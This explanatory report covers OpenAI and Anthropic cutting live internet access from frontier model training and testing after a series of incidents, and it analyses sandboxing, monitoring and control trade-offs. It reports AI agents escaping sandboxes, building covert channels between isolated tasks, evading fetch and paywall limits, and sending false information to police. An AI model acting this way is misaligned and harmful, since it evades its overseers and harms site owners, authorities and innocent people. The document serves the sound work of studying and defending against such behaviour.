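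Tests like these should rely first on isolation, which the evaluator controls and can verify. Even a misconduct rate of a few percent is too high for an agent that has been told to attack something and can reach the internet. The models' conduct matters more after release, because customers connect them to email, company records and the web so that they can act there. With no barrier between the model and real systems, users depend on filters, monitoring and the model's own restraint.

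## Training and testing AI models without the live internet

By late October 2026, OpenAI had taken all training of its most advanced models off the live internet, and Anthropic had done the same with its internal tests. Both companies had first responded to that summer's break-ins with pauses, stricter sandboxes and more monitoring, and took this further step only after more incidents came to light.

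### OpenAI's pauses in August

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that let the models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the scoring misses a shortcut, training reinforces it just as it would a legitimate solution, and an agent with internet access has more shortcuts available.

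The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI described these measures on August 18. Smaller runs continued so that staff could study how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI had another reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

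The new rules required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, as Artifactory had been in July. The strictest safeguards applied to Astra and to all work on hacking. Many projects stayed paused until staff could move them to the new environment, and safety research had priority.

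OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A pause within an hour could have interrupted much of the July attack, but it would be too late to stop a single harmful message.

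Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to move a sixth of them (20 ÷ 120) from that work to monitoring. OpenAI gave no dollar total but wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under criticism benefits from describing its precautions as expensive, but OpenAI must have made a real sacrifice by postponing its largest training run while competitors continued theirs.

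### A blocked search on September 20

Despite the August controls, an internal model in training got onto the internet on September 20 through a misconfigured network service. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI then paused its top training work for 11 days, until October 1.

The model's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog, not to complete a hacking test, according to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. When the search stalled, the model used a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot, presumably for help. This probably harmed no one, but a model attempting something harmful could have used the same gap.

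The incident weakened the case for isolating only dangerous work. In August, OpenAI had reserved its strictest safeguards for Astra and for hacking. But a model that cannot find an answer through a web search has much the same incentive to get around the barrier as one that cannot break into a simulated computer, even though searching seems harmless by comparison.

It also exposed a limit of the August design. OpenAI wanted to ensure that a single break-in would not get a model online, but a model may not need to break into a service that staff have misconfigured. A configuration error had also left Anthropic's tests online for months without anyone noticing. Such errors are easy to make and hard to see, which is a good reason to remove the underlying connection instead of relying on a filter.

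### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI announced on October 23 that its frontier models would train offline until better safeguards were in place. It based the decision on the current state of alignment research, its own monitoring, and "the security of internet infrastructure". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". The models still practice searching and browsing, but on saved copies of web pages. OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet.

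A model browsing the live web sends requests to servers run by other people, which may return a page, accept a form or, if they have a flaw, run a command. If the model browses a stored copy instead, its requests go no further than a machine that OpenAI controls, so it can read the page but cannot send anything to the site's owner. A simulated site can be more realistic because it can also accept a form, without doing anything with it. 凤凰网 reports that each agent's sandbox can reach only these offline resources, and not the live internet, the other sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

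This is network isolation but not an air gap, since some data still crosses automatically. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible because tests need some outside links to run and to let staff monitor them. The remaining links are much easier to guard than the whole web, but Artifactory was also a link that OpenAI kept for a limited purpose.

### AI agents as attackers of the new barrier

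OpenAI had teams of its strongest models, including a forthcoming model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack the new defenses. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, probably much less than another pause in frontier training would cost.

The agents found three classes of weakness:

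- Some agents combined several flaws to escape from the virtual machines that served as their sandboxes.
- Some found new paths to the internet.
- Some passed messages between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep apart, using hardware that the separate machines shared. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use, but a password or a request for help is short enough for a slow channel.

OpenAI added monitoring for the hidden channels. It also sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects that other organizations use to build sandboxes, which should have made those sandboxes safer too.

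The tests of hidden communication gave the agents favorable conditions. In most of them, OpenAI told the agents which way a message should travel or gave them a code to use. In another, it gave them only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents built a channel and agreed on a code themselves. These results show that the models can communicate secretly when asked, not that they would conspire unprompted. But OpenAI's agents had already set up a message board in the spring without being asked, so they also seem inclined to do so, at least where the route is easy.

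According to Constantin, OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. That is reassuring about the models that did the testing, but a model in training may become more capable than any of them, and a long training run gives it a huge number of attempts. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that the company does not know about. It will therefore have to repeat the exercise for each new generation, and the testing will always have been done by the previous one.

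Anthropic's advice to outside testers partly addresses this problem. Before a test, the model being tested should look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt should take place under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with the sandbox inside a second one. This catches flaws that an older model would have missed, but only if the new model reports its findings honestly.

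### Anthropic's restriction in October

That advice comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026. Anthropic acknowledged there that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When hacking tests resumed, they had no internet access by default, and the sandbox could connect only to the model itself. Testers had to verify this before every test. Anthropic would consider exceptions for tests that needed the internet, if it could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond its task.

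Anthropic also built a detector for escape attempts and unexpected internet access by models. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action works better against single harmful acts than an alert that staff have half an hour to assess, although an overly sensitive detector will also stop some harmless runs.

On October 9, Anthropic dropped the case-by-case approach for its own tests and cut live internet access for all of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude before the change. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required payment or an access token, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites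 belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. That seems fair for most of them. But Сизов (2026) adds, in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that a model sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. The police have to spend time on such a tip even if they soon discard it, and a more convincing one could have harmed an innocent person.

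The agents had been looking for things online, as OpenAI's model had in September. Сизов compares the cases to others in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites for information, including Australian government sites. Anthropic found its cases in a review that began in July, which suggests that its monitoring missed them when they happened. Because Anthropic learned of a false police report only afterward, it could not rely on monitoring alone, and cutting off internet access was the sensible choice.

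The UK AI Security Institute made a similar change. Internet access was standard in its hacking tests when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project, but it no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What is still connected

The two companies did not cut off the same things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
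| Training | Frontier models use a stored copy of the web | Outside the October restriction; riskier environments resumed after review or with new detectors |
| Internal tests | Stronger isolation, with some outside links | No live internet |
| Hacking tests by outside partners | Partners' own arrangements | No internet by default, with possible exceptions |
| Use by the company's own staff | Monitored | Monitored, with sandboxes or automatic checks for the most independent agents |
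| Public products | Online, with safeguards | Online, with safeguards |

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic's internet restriction covers only internal evaluations, although the incidents that led to it came from both tests and internal use. An employee who asks Claude to research something online could still set off the same behavior.

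OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, makes a similar division. It calls for sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the model is public. Isolation is therefore strictest during development and ends before release.

It is reasonable to treat models in development differently from released ones, because their safety training may be unfinished and testers often remove their filters on purpose. Released models also run with instructions and software that restrain them. OpenAI built a test after the July attack to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

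A hundredfold reduction is large, but the public uses these models far more than testers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 test runs and 1 of every 10,000 customer runs. A million customer runs a day would still produce 100 incidents a day. The real rate could be much lower, because most customers don't ask for anything like ExploitGym, and the test provides little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

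The filters on Anthropic's released models block prohibited hacking, such as writing malware, but might not stop a false report to the police, which involves no hacking. According to Сизов, Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. Customers want agents largely for those skills, so neither company can take its products offline without removing much of what it sells.

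### What a model cannot practice offline

Saved pages go out of date, and a model cannot log in to them, buy anything or get a reply from a person. A simulated shop or government office responds only in the ways its builders thought of. A model trained entirely on such copies will first encounter broken forms, changing prices and strangers' servers after training, perhaps while working for a customer. Developers could add a supervised trial on a small number of live sites whose owners have agreed to it, though this would reconnect the model to the internet.

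A stored copy of the web may also lack the page that a task requires, and impossible tasks encourage agents to break the rules. Anthropic tells testers to confirm in advance that each task has a solution. This is easier to check with a stored copy because its pages do not change between the check and the test. Every model also faces the same conditions, so developers can compare their scores more fairly.

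A model may notice that it is browsing a copy of the web, much as Anthropic's newer models recognized the company's simulated incidents as fake. It might then behave badly because nobody real can be hurt, or behave well because it suspects a test. Its behavior on a stored web is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on the live one, which may be the most serious drawback for safety research. But testing on the live web risks real harm, such as false police reports, so the companies are probably right to accept this drawback for now.

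Anthropic now advises testers to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the old wording becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, as happened in the incidents Anthropic reported in July. The new wording applies whether or not the model can connect.

The engineering also takes people away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in April, before it knew of the incidents. Its product teams paused most new features, and by early summer most teams had met the goals that allowed them to return. The effort covered much more than test environments, including blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default, but it missed the outside tests where the July incidents occurred. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety after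 its own incident.

### Disconnecting the sandbox or the whole data center

Some critics thought OpenAI should have cut the link much earlier. The Stack quoted Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, who questioned why the sandboxes in the July tests could reach a service that fetched software from outside, and called this access "entirely unnecessary". He is probably right about a fixed set of tests, since staff could have loaded the software in advance. That is harder for training, where tasks change constantly and staff would have to keep adding and checking new packages. OpenAI nevertheless conceded part of his point when it later removed vulnerable shared services.

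In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that almost every post they wrote drew several comments from the public asking why the company could not simply disconnect its models. The engineer thought these comments showed how little most people understood about the problems frontier companies face. A month later, the company did disconnect its models during training, so the commenters were closer to right than the engineer had thought.

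Disconnecting a whole data center draws stronger objections than isolating an agent's sandbox. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that research teams would in effect have to move to where the data centers are, such as Iowa. He doubted that the security gain would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. OpenAI's October change avoids the problem because it isolates the agent's sandbox but still lets a researcher in another city start a run and read the results.

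The cheaper measure also protects against less. If a model escapes from its sandbox onto the research computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, an isolated data center would still keep it off the internet. The value of that isolation depends on how often sandboxes fail, and OpenAI's own testers got out of hardened virtual machines. As a compromise, the draft standard for RAND's highest security level describes an isolated research network that links several cities over encrypted lines. Researchers could work from offices on that network without moving near the data center, but the company would have to trust the lines between sites and give up easy access to outside tools.

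Adler's doubt about acting alone would matter less if every leading company had to meet the same rule. The work would still be expensive, but no company would fall behind its competitors by doing it. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of development. A requirement to train offline would fit that description fairly well, since an inspector could check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet.
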